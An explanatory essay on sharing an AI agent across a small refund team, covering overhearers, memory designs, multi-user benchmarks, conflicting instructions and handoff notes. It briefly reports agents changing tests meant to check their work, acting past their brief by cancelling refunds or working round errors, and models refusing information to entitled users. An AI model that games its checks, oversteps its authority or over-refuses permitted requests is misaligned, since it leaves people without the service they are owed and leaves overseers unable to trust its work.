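The number of groups that could have their own common ground grows quickly with team size. Each of n participants is either in or out of a group, which gives 2^n combinations. Leaving out the n combinations with one member and the one with none gives 2^n − n − 1 groups. Ana, Ben, Chloe and the agent can form 11 groups (six pairs, four threes and the whole team), and the agent belongs to seven of them. Six participants can form 57 groups, of which only 15 are pairs. Most of these groups never discuss anything separately, so these counts are upper limits.

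### Addressees, side participants and overhearers

In *Hearers and Speech Acts* (1982), Clark and Thomas Carlson distinguished people by their role in a conversation. A speaker talks to an addressee. A side participant belongs to the conversation but is not the current addressee. An overhearer is outside the conversation and has no rights or responsibilities in it. *It Couldn’t Help But Overhear* (2024) adds Clark's later division of overhearers into bystanders, whose presence the speaker knows about, and eavesdroppers, who listen secretly or afterward.

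Clark and Carlson argued that a speaker who addresses one member of a group also informs the others of what she is saying to that person. If Ana writes in the team's channel "Ben, please hold your replies until noon", she asks Ben to wait and also informs her teammate Chloe that she has asked him. In a private message, she would only be asking Ben.

In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark tested how much of a conversation an overhearer understands. In their version of the tangram card task, a third person heard everything the director and the matcher said and tried to arrange the cards too. Overhearers were less accurate than matchers, and those who started listening late, when the pair had already settled on names, did worse than those who had listened from the beginning. A matcher who is lost can ask, and the pair keeps talking until he understands, but they don't wait for the overhearer. Even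 so, in a 1999 study by Fox Tree, which Catchpole builds on in *Interaction in dialogue* (2006), overhearers identified figures more accurately from a dialogue than from a monologue.

*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) looked at the same question from the speaker's side. In 32 groups of three students, a director played six rounds with one matcher and then six with another. The second matcher had spent the first six rounds in one of four places. The table shows how directors treated the second matcher in their first round together.

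| Where the second matcher had been | Director's words per figure | Time for the round | Figures introduced with a settled name, such as "the stair climber" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the director's table, as a silent side participant | 15 | 70 seconds | 86% |
| In the next room, seeing and hearing everything on a monitor | 23 | 128 seconds | 50% |
| In the same room, hearing everything but unable to see the figures | 46 | 217 seconds | 18% |
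| Elsewhere, doing something else | 30 | 196 seconds | 10% |

The directors knew that the students in the first two rows had the same information, but they relied on it much less with those who had watched from next door. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that a speaker can take silence for understanding when the listener sits with them and visibly pays attention. A person watching on a monitor has not accepted the same responsibility for speaking up. Each row is based on only eight groups, and the students in the second row came from a different university, though the four sets of directors had performed alike in the first six rounds.

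An agent that reads the team's channel overnight is an eavesdropper in Clark's sense. It can read the messages, but nobody wrote them with the agent in mind or checked how it understood them. Adding the agent to the channel does not necessarily make it a side participant, because the software may pass on only the messages that mention it. The agent then appears in the list of members but has missed most of the conversation.

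### Ben's private thread

On Tuesday the agent sent "refunds moved" only to Ben. Chloe had missed the meeting. The table shows what each team member knew by that evening.

| | What they have, right or wrong | What they take the others to know |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | It has moved 700 and has told Ben "refunds moved". It has nothing about Canada | It has no record of what Ana or Chloe has heard |
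| Ana | 700 have moved, and Canadian refunds stay with the old provider | She thinks the agent has the decision, and does not know that it has written to Ben |
| Ben | Canadian refunds stay with the old provider, and all 1,200 have moved (wrong) | He thinks the agent has the decision and that Ana received the same message as he did |
| Chloe | She takes over on Wednesday | She thinks that Ana and the agent have the full picture between them |

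Ben could have exposed the problem at the meeting. If all 1,200 refunds had moved, it made no sense to decide that the Canadian ones should stay where they were. He kept quiet because Ana was in charge of the job, and he assumed she had seen the message and allowed for it. If the agent had written to Ben in the team's channel, Ana would have been a side participant. She could have replied that the job was only partly done, and Ben and Chloe would both have seen the correction.

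Private threads are still useful for asking basic questions and for mentioning things about customers that colleagues don't need to read. But the state of a shared job should be visible to everyone who depends on it. If Ben asks about it privately, the agent can reply to him and post the same answer in the channel.

### Three ways to arrange the agent's memory

Only the agent took part in both Ana's conversation and Ben's, so it was in the best position to compare them. Whether it can do so depends on how the team has set up the agent's memory. The team has three options, each with its own problems: one memory shared across all threads, a separate memory for each person, or a shared memory with rules about who may read what.

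| Design | What might happen on Wednesday | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| One shared memory | Chloe asks why one refund is urgent, and the agent repeats what Ben wrote about the customer's illness | Disclosure |
| One memory per person | Ben asks how many refunds have moved and gets "all of them", while Ana gets 700 | Contradictory answers |
| Shared memory with access rules | Chloe asks what customers have heard, and the agent finds nothing that she may read | Silence about something a colleague needs |

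*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites a finding that one user's information can reach another through ordinary use, without an attacker. It also describes Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues that tags each memory with its origin and represents permissions as a network of links.

In *AIM* (2026), a language model labels each memory as private or shared, so users don't have to. The search index, which is ordinary software, then enforces the label, so a private memory cannot turn up in anyone else's search. This is safer than telling a model to keep a secret, because the model answering Chloe never receives the text. But the protection depends on correct labels, so if the labelling model marks the customer's illness as shared, anyone's search can return it.

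Another approach is to leave conversations out of shared memory. The shared workspace in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) keeps task settings, generated code and versions of the output, but not chat transcripts. Owners control everything in it, stewards can edit, and viewers can ask questions and add their own data. Ben's remarks could not leak from such a store, but nobody could learn from it that he had the wrong number either.

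The silence in the third row is the hardest failure to notice because the agent has followed the rules. Chloe gets no result and may conclude that nobody has told customers anything. The agent could ask Ben for permission to share the one fact she needs, or suggest that she talk to him. Even that suggestion reveals that Ben has relevant information, which is harmless for refunds but not for a planned dismissal.

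*GateMem* (2026) jointly tests whether shared memories help people who are entitled to the information, refuse those who are not, and keep deleted information from coming back. It finds a consistent tension among these three goals across many systems and models, and concludes that current memory agents are "far from reliable deployment in shared institutional environments".

### How current models handle several users

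Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on three tasks with simulated office workers. In the first, users gave conflicting instructions, and the model had to choose which to follow and carry them out. In the second, it had to guard restricted information, such as salaries, from people who lied about their authority or pressured it, while still giving it to those entitled to it. In the third, it had to schedule meetings. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models.

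| Model | Choosing the right instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Serving entitled users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

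GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.2 rarely leaked information, but they often failed to answer people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but protected information less well, and its protection score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. A team that tests an agent with one forbidden question and gets a refusal therefore learns little about how the agent will behave later in a long conversation.

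Yang, Zhu and colleagues also reran the second task with one user at a time. GPT-5.2 then served entitled users almost perfectly (99.5), but its protection score fell from 100 to 68. Claude Sonnet 4.5's protection score rose, from 78 with several users to 90 with one. A test with a single user is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave in a group.

### Remembering a group chat

Even with access rules, the agent has to find the right information, which is difficult in group chats. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) points out that people in these chats follow different topics, take different positions and revise what they said, so the agent's memory has to record who said what, what each person thinks and what the group has agreed. For example, the agent needs to know whether "Canadian refunds stay" was Ana's suggestion or the meeting's decision.

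*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well memory systems handle conversations among many people. The benchmark has 745 questions about 120,000 messages, divided equally among finance, technology, healthcare and manufacturing, according to *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026), which also uses it. The best system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 27.1% on questions about facts that had changed and 37.7% on questions about terms that different people used differently.

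BM25, a decades-old method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question, matched or outperformed most of the dedicated memory systems. Yang, Lai and colleagues conclude that these systems lose the structure and exact wording of a chat when they store it. A team can easily guard against this by keeping the original messages and letting its agent search them by keyword.

Search alone will not be enough. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Li, 2026) presents a benchmark built from conversations in several groups, totaling over a million tokens. Even when given the right messages, models answered only 26% of the questions that required them to combine several people's statements. They also failed questions about time when the messages had only dates, and needed an explicit statement of which version replaced which. The refund agent likewise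 could not tell from the date on the meeting notes alone that the Canadian decision replaces part of Ana's instruction.

### Requests that conflict

Suppose that on Wednesday Ben asks the agent, in his thread, to move one Canadian customer's refund that day because the customer is threatening to sue. Ana has told the agent to leave all Canadian refunds alone. Chloe wants every transfer stopped until she has closed the month's accounts.

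An agent should treat a later message as replacing an earlier one only if the same person sent it or the new sender has authority over the matter. Seniority can't settle conflicts in the refund team, because nobody outranks anybody else. Yang, Zhu and colleagues used a fixed ranking in their test, but say this was only a convenience for the benchmark. In real use, they want authority to come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and they want people to be able to contest the agent's decision. In the refund team, the person in charge of the job would decide which refunds move, Chloe would decide when the accounts close, and Ben would decide what to tell customers.

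Because a pause is easier to undo than a payment, the agent can obey Chloe's request to pause at once while it checks with whoever is in charge of the job, but it needs clear authority before it moves Ben's refund. It should tell everyone concerned what it is holding back and who will decide. A pause should expire unless the person in charge confirms it, because otherwise anyone could keep 500 customers waiting indefinitely.

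The first column of scores in the table above measures how well each model chose which instructions to accept. The score is twice the number of instructions the model accepted correctly, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. For example, a model that should accept four instructions and accepts three, two of them correctly, scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 4), or 57%. GPT-5.2 averaged 57%, mostly accepted too few instructions, and chose exactly the right set in 11% of cases.

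Models also carried out the chosen instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. When the researchers gave four older models only the instructions of the highest-ranked users, the two weaker ones improved by 6 and 11 points, GPT-5.2 did not change, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7 points worse. This suggests that accuracy may have fallen partly because some of the conflicting instructions were harder to carry out.

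Job titles influenced one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its score fell 6.7 points when the researchers gave the highest authority to the most junior title and stated that authority followed ownership of the task. The other three models followed the stated order as well as before. A written register of everyone's identity and authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised one model's score by 7 points and lowered another's by 6. Yang, Zhu and colleagues therefore argue for authorisation checks outside the model. For example, the payment software could reject a transfer that the person in charge has not approved.

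The order of the messages can matter too. The software that Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested has only one role for users, so messages from several people have to be combined under that role, with names attached. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and scored almost 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting instructions were in one message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. When they were in separate messages, the models followed the first between 23% and 63% of the time. If Ben's request comes before Ana's in a combined message, the agent may follow it for that reason alone. A team can test for this by swapping the order and checking whether the agent's choice changes.

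### Agents that slow a group down

A group can also disagree without noticing, as Ana and Ben did about the number of refunds. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (AAMAS 2026), Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy studied what they call friction, in which an agent interrupts a discussion with questions when its members' beliefs diverge.

In one of the two tasks, a group sees four cards marked A, D, 4 and 7 and must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the A and the 7 can break the rule, but people are often tempted to turn the 4. In a sample dialogue, the agent asks whether checking the 4 would reveal anything, and the group settles on A and 7.

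Common training methods assume that the agent's message has the effect it aims for. In a group, other people reinterpret or ignore it. Nath and colleagues therefore write the probability that an effect a follows in situation s as

P(a | s) = Σ π_I(a′ | s) · π_C(a | s, a′)

where the sum runs over everything the agent might say (a′), π_I is the probability that it says it, and π_C is the probability that the others turn it into a. Suppose the agent always asks "Have all the refunds moved?" so that somebody will check the provider's records. If the team checks 30% of the time and otherwise just answers "yes", the probability of a check is 0.3. They prove that an agent trained in the usual way is optimal only if the others never alter the effect of what it says.

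Small agents based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters were trained by six methods, one of which was designed for friction. In the card task, the friction method gave the most accurate answers, scoring 0.53 against 0.47 for the next best method when the agent's partners were instructed to reinterpret its questions. In the other task, where groups work out the weights of blocks, the friction method with the same instruction led groups to agree on 8.3 facts on average, against 5.8 for the next best. Without the instruction, another method produced more agreement about the blocks (5.7 facts against 5.1). The friction method also never led on the measure of common ground in the card task, so its gain in accuracy is more consistent than its gain in agreement.

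GPT-4o played every other group member, so the experiment does not show how people would react. Nath and colleagues say the next step is a study with people, who might find the questions tiresome. If the refund agent asked three people to spend two minutes each writing down how many refunds had moved, asking would save time on average only if it had more than a 2% chance of preventing a five-hour repair. When the agent already knows who is wrong, as it could from Ben's thread, a private correction is quicker and less embarrassing for Ben.

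### One shared agent, or one for each person

Ana, Ben and Chloe could each have a personal agent instead of sharing one, and the three agents could exchange messages. The main argument for this is that developers train models to serve one user at a time. Ben's agent would follow only Ben's instructions, and it could not reveal Chloe's secrets because it would not have them. When interests conflict, as in negotiating who works over the holidays, people may also want an agent on their side.

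The scheduling results seem to support this. When Yang, Zhu and colleagues let a single organiser speak for all the participants, with access to all their calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points for each of the four models they tested. Keeping track of several people was evidently a large part of the difficulty. But personal agents would first have to get the calendars from one another, and they are likely to have trouble with that exchange. In the household experiment by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, agents that exchanged messages completed fewer tasks than silent ones, largely because they mentioned objects that neither had seen.

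If three people each have their own agent instead of sharing one, there are also six participants rather than four. That raises the number of groups that could have separate common ground from 11 to 57. Ana would have to tell her agent about the Canada exception, and her agent would have to tell whichever agent was moving the refunds. Each step adds a chance of losing the exception.

With one shared agent, Ana has to tell only one agent about Canada, and everybody can get the same number from it. But the agent has to keep secrets and settle conflicting requests, which current models do unreliably, and a mistake in its memory reaches the whole team. One agent still looks like the better choice for the refund job, because the three people want the same outcome, most of the facts are not confidential, and the worst failures came from information that did not reach someone. Ben could keep a private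 thread for drafting his replies, as long as the agent takes its refund counts from the shared record and corrects him in that thread when a draft contradicts the record.

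## Handing over unfinished work

Ana, the agent and the people at the meeting each know part of what Chloe needs to learn in a few minutes when she takes over the refund job on Wednesday. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a hospital handoff as a transfer of patient information and accountability between two health professionals. Handoffs in other kinds of work require both too. For an unfinished job, the information includes the state of the work, the reasons behind it, what somebody has checked and what is still uncertain. The handoff must also make clear who is responsible from now on.

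Chloe could work out the state from the providers' records, but the other parts are harder to recover. The records contain 700 transfers but not the reason for treating Canada differently, and Lindley and colleagues found that people seldom record such reasons where an agent can read them. The records also don't show whether anybody compared the amounts. If nobody mentions a doubt, Chloe will assume there is none. A person has to remain responsible for the work even if an agent takes it over, and if nobody settles who that is, Chloe and Ana may each expect the other to tell the agent about Canada.

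### Between hospital doctors

The best evidence that better handoffs prevent mistakes comes from hospitals, where doctors pass on their patients at the end of each shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied children's wards in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months, introduced a programme called I-PASS over the next six, then counted again for six months at the same time of year. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, in which the doctor taking over restates the main points.

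In the study of 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4).

No hospital served as a control during the same months, so something else could have caused the improvement. But the rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions), so the patients probably did not just become easier to treat. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in, but the doctors who classified each incident did not.

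It is less clear which part of the programme helped. The doctors also had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and feedback from senior colleagues who watched their handoffs, so a team that copies only the five headings may not get the same result. Written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. After a later programme in orthopaedic surgery, most staff who answered a survey thought that communication and safety had improved, but *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* found no significant change in readmissions, infections or other clinical outcomes among about 2,000 patients, though many things besides handoffs affect those outcomes.

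I-PASS adds two useful things to the five parts of a handoff. It starts with urgency, so the receiver knows what to read first, and it ends with the receiver summarizing the handoff back to the sender.

### From one agent to another

An agent that takes over from another has no memory of the earlier work, so it has to reconstruct whatever the handoff omits. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured the effort this takes. An agent began 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in public code repositories. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit, after the first check of an edit, and after its first edit in response to a failed check. Not every run reached the third point, so there were 181 interruptions.

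At each interruption, the researchers froze the files and had a second agent continue from them. It received one of four kinds of handoff:

- the original task and the files, with no account of the earlier work
- the files and the first agent's full trace
- the files and a free-form summary
- the files and a structured note with fixed fields

Software filled in some fields of the structured note, such as the changed files and the latest test command. A model wrote the others, including the remaining uncertainty and the recommended next action. The table shows the share of tasks the second agent solved and the median number of steps it took, where a step is either a model action or a tool result. An asterisk marks a solved rate that differs significantly from the rate with files alone.

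| Second agent's model | Files only | Full trace | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99 steps, 46.4% | 41 steps, 52.5%* | 53 steps, 51.4% | 55 steps, 50.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49 steps, 42.5% | 21 steps, 49.2%* | 33 steps, 44.2% | 39 steps, 43.6% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 175 steps, 34.3% | 73 steps, 49.2%* | 123 steps, 43.6%* | 125 steps, 44.8%* |

Any record of the earlier work reduced the median number of steps by between 20% and 59%. The reduction held when the researchers repeated some of the runs and when other models did the first part of the work. It does not account for the effort of writing the notes.

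Gains in solved tasks were smaller. With notes, only Devstral improved significantly. The full trace helped all three models, but the evidence is weaker for Qwen and Gemma, whose p-values were about 0.03 in a set of nine comparisons with no correction for multiple testing.

The solved rates also combine two different jobs. At 61 of the 181 interruptions, the first agent had already solved the task, and the second only had to leave the solution intact. Devstral did so 77% of the time with files alone and 98% of the time with a summary, so a record can help the second agent avoid breaking finished work. At another 110 interruptions, the task was still unsolved, and the second agents solved only 24% to 28% of these tasks, even with the most helpful kind of record for each model.

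Notes were most useful when they included what the first agent had checked. In one task, only the agent with the structured note succeeded. That note named the relevant test and recorded a doubt about the first agent's partial fix. In another task, the structured note left it unclear whether the checks had passed, and the agent that received it failed, while the agents with the summary and the trace succeeded. Some agents trusted the earlier agent's interpretation too much, despite instructions to treat it as history and verify it.

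All three models are small and open, so this experiment cannot show whether a stronger model would reconstruct the earlier work more quickly or make better use of a note.

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Their benchmark, HSC-Bench, has 1,039 tasks. In 300, the receiving model has to find the code relevant to a problem that another model has begun to investigate. The other 739 are synthetic. In one, an earlier model has already changed a customer's address, and the receiving model only has to report on the order.

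In the main comparison, the receiver got the same number of tokens either from the end of the earlier transcript or as a structured record of facts, commitments, finished actions and remaining work. The structured records helped all six models find the relevant code. These records kept 93% of the relevant file paths the first model had come across, while the end of the transcript kept 13%.

On the synthetic tasks, a model passed only if it met every requirement. GPT-5.4 had the best results, and the researchers tried it with five kinds of context:

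| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| End of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Prose summary of the same length | 42.8% |
| Structured record of the same length | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, stated directly | 85.3% |

The last row uses information the researchers took from the answers, which a real handoff would not have. But the 27-point gap between the last two rows shows that GPT-5.4 often failed to work out what was now true even when it had the full history of events. A note should therefore state the current position, such as "50 Canadian refunds are in the wrong place", so that the receiver does not have to infer it from a list of events.

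The advantage of structured records depends partly on the scoring. Structured records raised the pass rate of all six models by 7 to 12 points. When Li and colleagues also required the order's status field to be right, structured records did worse than the end of the transcript for five of the six models, though only one of these five differences was clearly more than chance. The tasks also favour records of earlier events, because the researchers kept only tasks that a model could not solve without the history. In ordinary work, the last few messages may often be enough.

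In 19 tasks where the context plainly included the completed address change, some models still repeated the change, in two of the 114 runs with a structured record. Paying a refund twice does harm, unlike changing an address twice, so the payment software should reject a second transfer with the same refund number, whatever the agent has read.

In both experiments, a full record worked better than a note. But the traces in the first were already about nine times as long as the notes (87,000 characters against 10,000 in the median opening prompt), and the trace of a job that runs for days would outgrow the context window. A sensible compromise is to give the receiver a structured note and a way to search the saved trace, though neither experiment tested this combination.

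### From an agent to a person

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which cites this figure, points out that companies designed code review for authors who stay and can answer questions later. When an agent's session ends, there is nobody to ask, and although a new session can search the trace, it has to reconstruct the reasons for the code just as a person would.

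People who supervise automation tend to lose track of it (the out-of-the-loop problem), which affects how well they can continue the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent, based on GPT-4.1, that edited their code directly. The comparison group used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so these students wrote or adapted the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it, and then added three features without the agent.

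Students who used the agent finished the game faster and more accurately but understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, although they could review every edit and read a summary of the agent's work. They did slightly better at adding the features, but only because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who used the agent did worse. Students who pasted the task into the prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

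The students were present throughout, so a person who arrives after the agent has finished might understand the work less well. But nobody had told the students that questions would follow, and someone who expects to take over a job may read more carefully. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, although a better one would probably widen the gap between finishing the work and understanding it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reviewing an agent's finished work missed small but important errors when they read a detailed list of its steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. This is a concern for handoffs because a confident receiver has less reason to ask questions.

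Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a diagram in *From Review to Reuse*. Their software turns an agent's trace into a graph of steps, with lines showing which results each step used. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed runs that contained errors, some from the prompt and some from the agent. They understood the runs better and detected more errors with the graph than without it. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources, such as the graph and the output. Some errors were impossible to see in the output alone. A graph of the refund job would show a step that reads the list of open refunds and a step that moves them, with no step in between that looks up countries. Chloe could notice the gap if she knew that countries mattered.

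Neither study asked people to continue the work. The nearest experiment is *Echoes of AI* (2025), in which developers working without AI extended unfamiliar programs that other people had written with or without AI assistants. It gave no clear evidence that either kind of program was easier to extend. That is mildly reassuring, but people had written and finished the AI-assisted programs, and an agent's half-finished work may be harder to take over. Studies that time people taking over such work are hard to find.

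People also seem to ask fewer questions about agents' work. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), comments about understanding made up 31% of human reviewers' comments on code written by people and 17% of their comments on code written by agents. The agents' code may have been easier to follow, or the reviewers may have seen little point in asking an author that would not be there to learn from the answer.

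Someone can read a summary without understanding the work, so a team can test the person taking it over. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose a pattern called distributed expertise with tested handover. Before a team relies on a handover, the receiving group has to find the right experts, explain the limits of what it is taking on, apply the knowledge and name the questions that are still open. The team records any gaps and follows them up. Somebody still has to transfer responsibility explicitly after the group passes the test.

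Microsoft Copilot Studio can transfer a customer's conversation with an agent, including its history, to a human representative. Intercom's Fin can add a summary of what the agent tried. Neither product's documentation describes a check that the representative has understood.

Agents often finish before anyone has learned enough to pass a test. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest a second pattern, in which people learn while the agent keeps working, by reconstructing a fault or practising on recorded cases. Learning has to come first only when someone is about to make a decision that depends on it. In the refund job, the agent can move the 350 remaining refunds from other countries before Chloe understands how the transfer software works, but she needs to understand the Canadian exception before she decides anything about the 50 Canadian refunds.

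Both patterns are proposals. The paper illustrates them with two invented cases and does not measure anyone's understanding. The hospital programme is the closest thing to evidence because it included restatement by the receiver, but the effect of the restatement cannot be separated from that of the training.

### From a person to an agent

Ana's instruction to move all 1,200 refunds was also a handoff. Many people would never give a colleague a one-line brief for a job this size, but they give one to an agent, partly because it starts work without complaint. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions* (2026) notes that, in requirements engineering, developers now have to write specifications precise enough to guide an agent, often with no person to interpret or validate them later. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) contrasts agents with compilers,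 the programs that translate code for a computer to run. Agents infer what an instruction leaves open, and they may even change the tests meant to check their work.

People leave things unsaid because a colleague would already know them or would ask. The table applies this to the refund job.

| What Ana did not say | What a colleague would probably do | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Why the refunds are moving | Notice when a new decision changes the job | Carry on until the list is empty |
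| What counts as finished | Check that customers can expect their money | Stop when the last transfer goes through |
| What it may change | Ask before cancelling a refund that won't transfer | Cancel the refund and create a new one |
| When to stop | Call Ana after several strange errors | Keep trying, or find a way round them |
| Who decides about exceptions | Ask Ana, or Chloe if it concerns the accounts | Follow whoever wrote last |

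A longer instruction would cover some of these, but people cannot list assumptions they don't notice they are making. Ana could get further by asking the agent to write down its assumptions before it starts. A line such as "I will treat every country the same way" would have given her something to disagree with, or at least to remember when Canada came up that afternoon. The finding that a display of assumptions made reviewers faster but no more accurate is a reason not to rely on such a list alone. Ana can also ask what the agent would do in a particular case, such as a refund that fails twice.

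Reasons are worth including even when the agent could do the job without them. An instruction covers the cases its writer thought of, and a reason helps the agent handle others. If Ana explains that the company is moving refunds because it is closing its account with the old provider, an agent that finds a refund created on Tuesday afternoon can infer that it should move too. If the team then decides to keep the account open for Canada, Ana can see that the explanation is out of date and that the instruction probably is too.

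### A note for Chloe

If the agent wrote the handoff note on its own, it might write: "700 of 1,200 refunds moved. No errors. Next step: move the remaining 500." The counts match the providers' records, but the note would lead Chloe to move another 150 refunds to the wrong place. Adding an uncertainty field to the form would not help, because the agent would enter "none". A correct note needs both the agent's records and the meeting's decision, and on Wednesday morning only someone who was at the meeting can combine them.

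Suppose that Ana has paused the agent, compared the moved refunds with the customers' countries and found the 50. Suppose also that the team made the exception because the new provider, which takes five working days to pay, would send Canadian customers US dollars. Ana could write:

> **Refund job, from Ana to Chloe, Wednesday 09:30**<br>
> **Urgent:** bring the 50 Canadian refunds that the agent moved on Tuesday back to the old provider before the new one pays them next Tuesday.<br>
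> **Then:** move the 350 non-Canadian refunds that are still with the old provider. Leave the other 150 Canadian refunds there.<br>
> **Now:** the new provider has 700 refunds (650 non-Canadian, 50 Canadian). The old one has 500 (350 non-Canadian, 150 Canadian). I have paused the agent. Tell it about the Canadian decision before you restart it.<br>
> **Why:** we decided on Tuesday afternoon to keep all 200 Canadian refunds with the old provider, because the new one would pay them in US dollars. This replaces my instruction to move everything.<br>
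> **Checked:** I counted the refunds by country in both providers' records at 09:15. Nobody has checked the amounts.<br>
> **Uncertain:** I don't know how long it takes to bring refunds back. Ben thought that all 1,200 had moved, and I don't know what he has told customers.<br>
> **Responsible:** I am, until you have replied with your plan and I have confirmed it. After that, you are. Ask me about Canada and Ben about customers.

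The note has all five parts of a handoff. The state is under "Now", and the counts add up to 1,200. The reason comes with the instruction it replaces, so Chloe will not treat Ana's older message as current if she finds it in the agent's trace. "Checked" gives the time, the source and what Ana did not check. Without that last detail, Chloe could reasonably assume the 650 other transfers were correct in every respect. Chloe can act on the uncertain items by calling the provider and Ben before she does anything else. Ana stays responsible until she has confirmed Chloe's plan, so someone is always in charge of the job.

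Chloe might reply, "I'll bring back 50, move 350 and leave 150. That puts 1,000 with the new provider and 200 with the old one." The 1,000 is not in the note, so she must have worked it out, which is better evidence of understanding than "Got it". But she could have done the arithmetic without understanding the exception. Ana can check by asking about a case the note does not cover, such as where a Canadian refund created that morning should go. If Chloe says the old provider, because the new one would pay it in US dollars, she can probably handle other cases that Ana did not think of.
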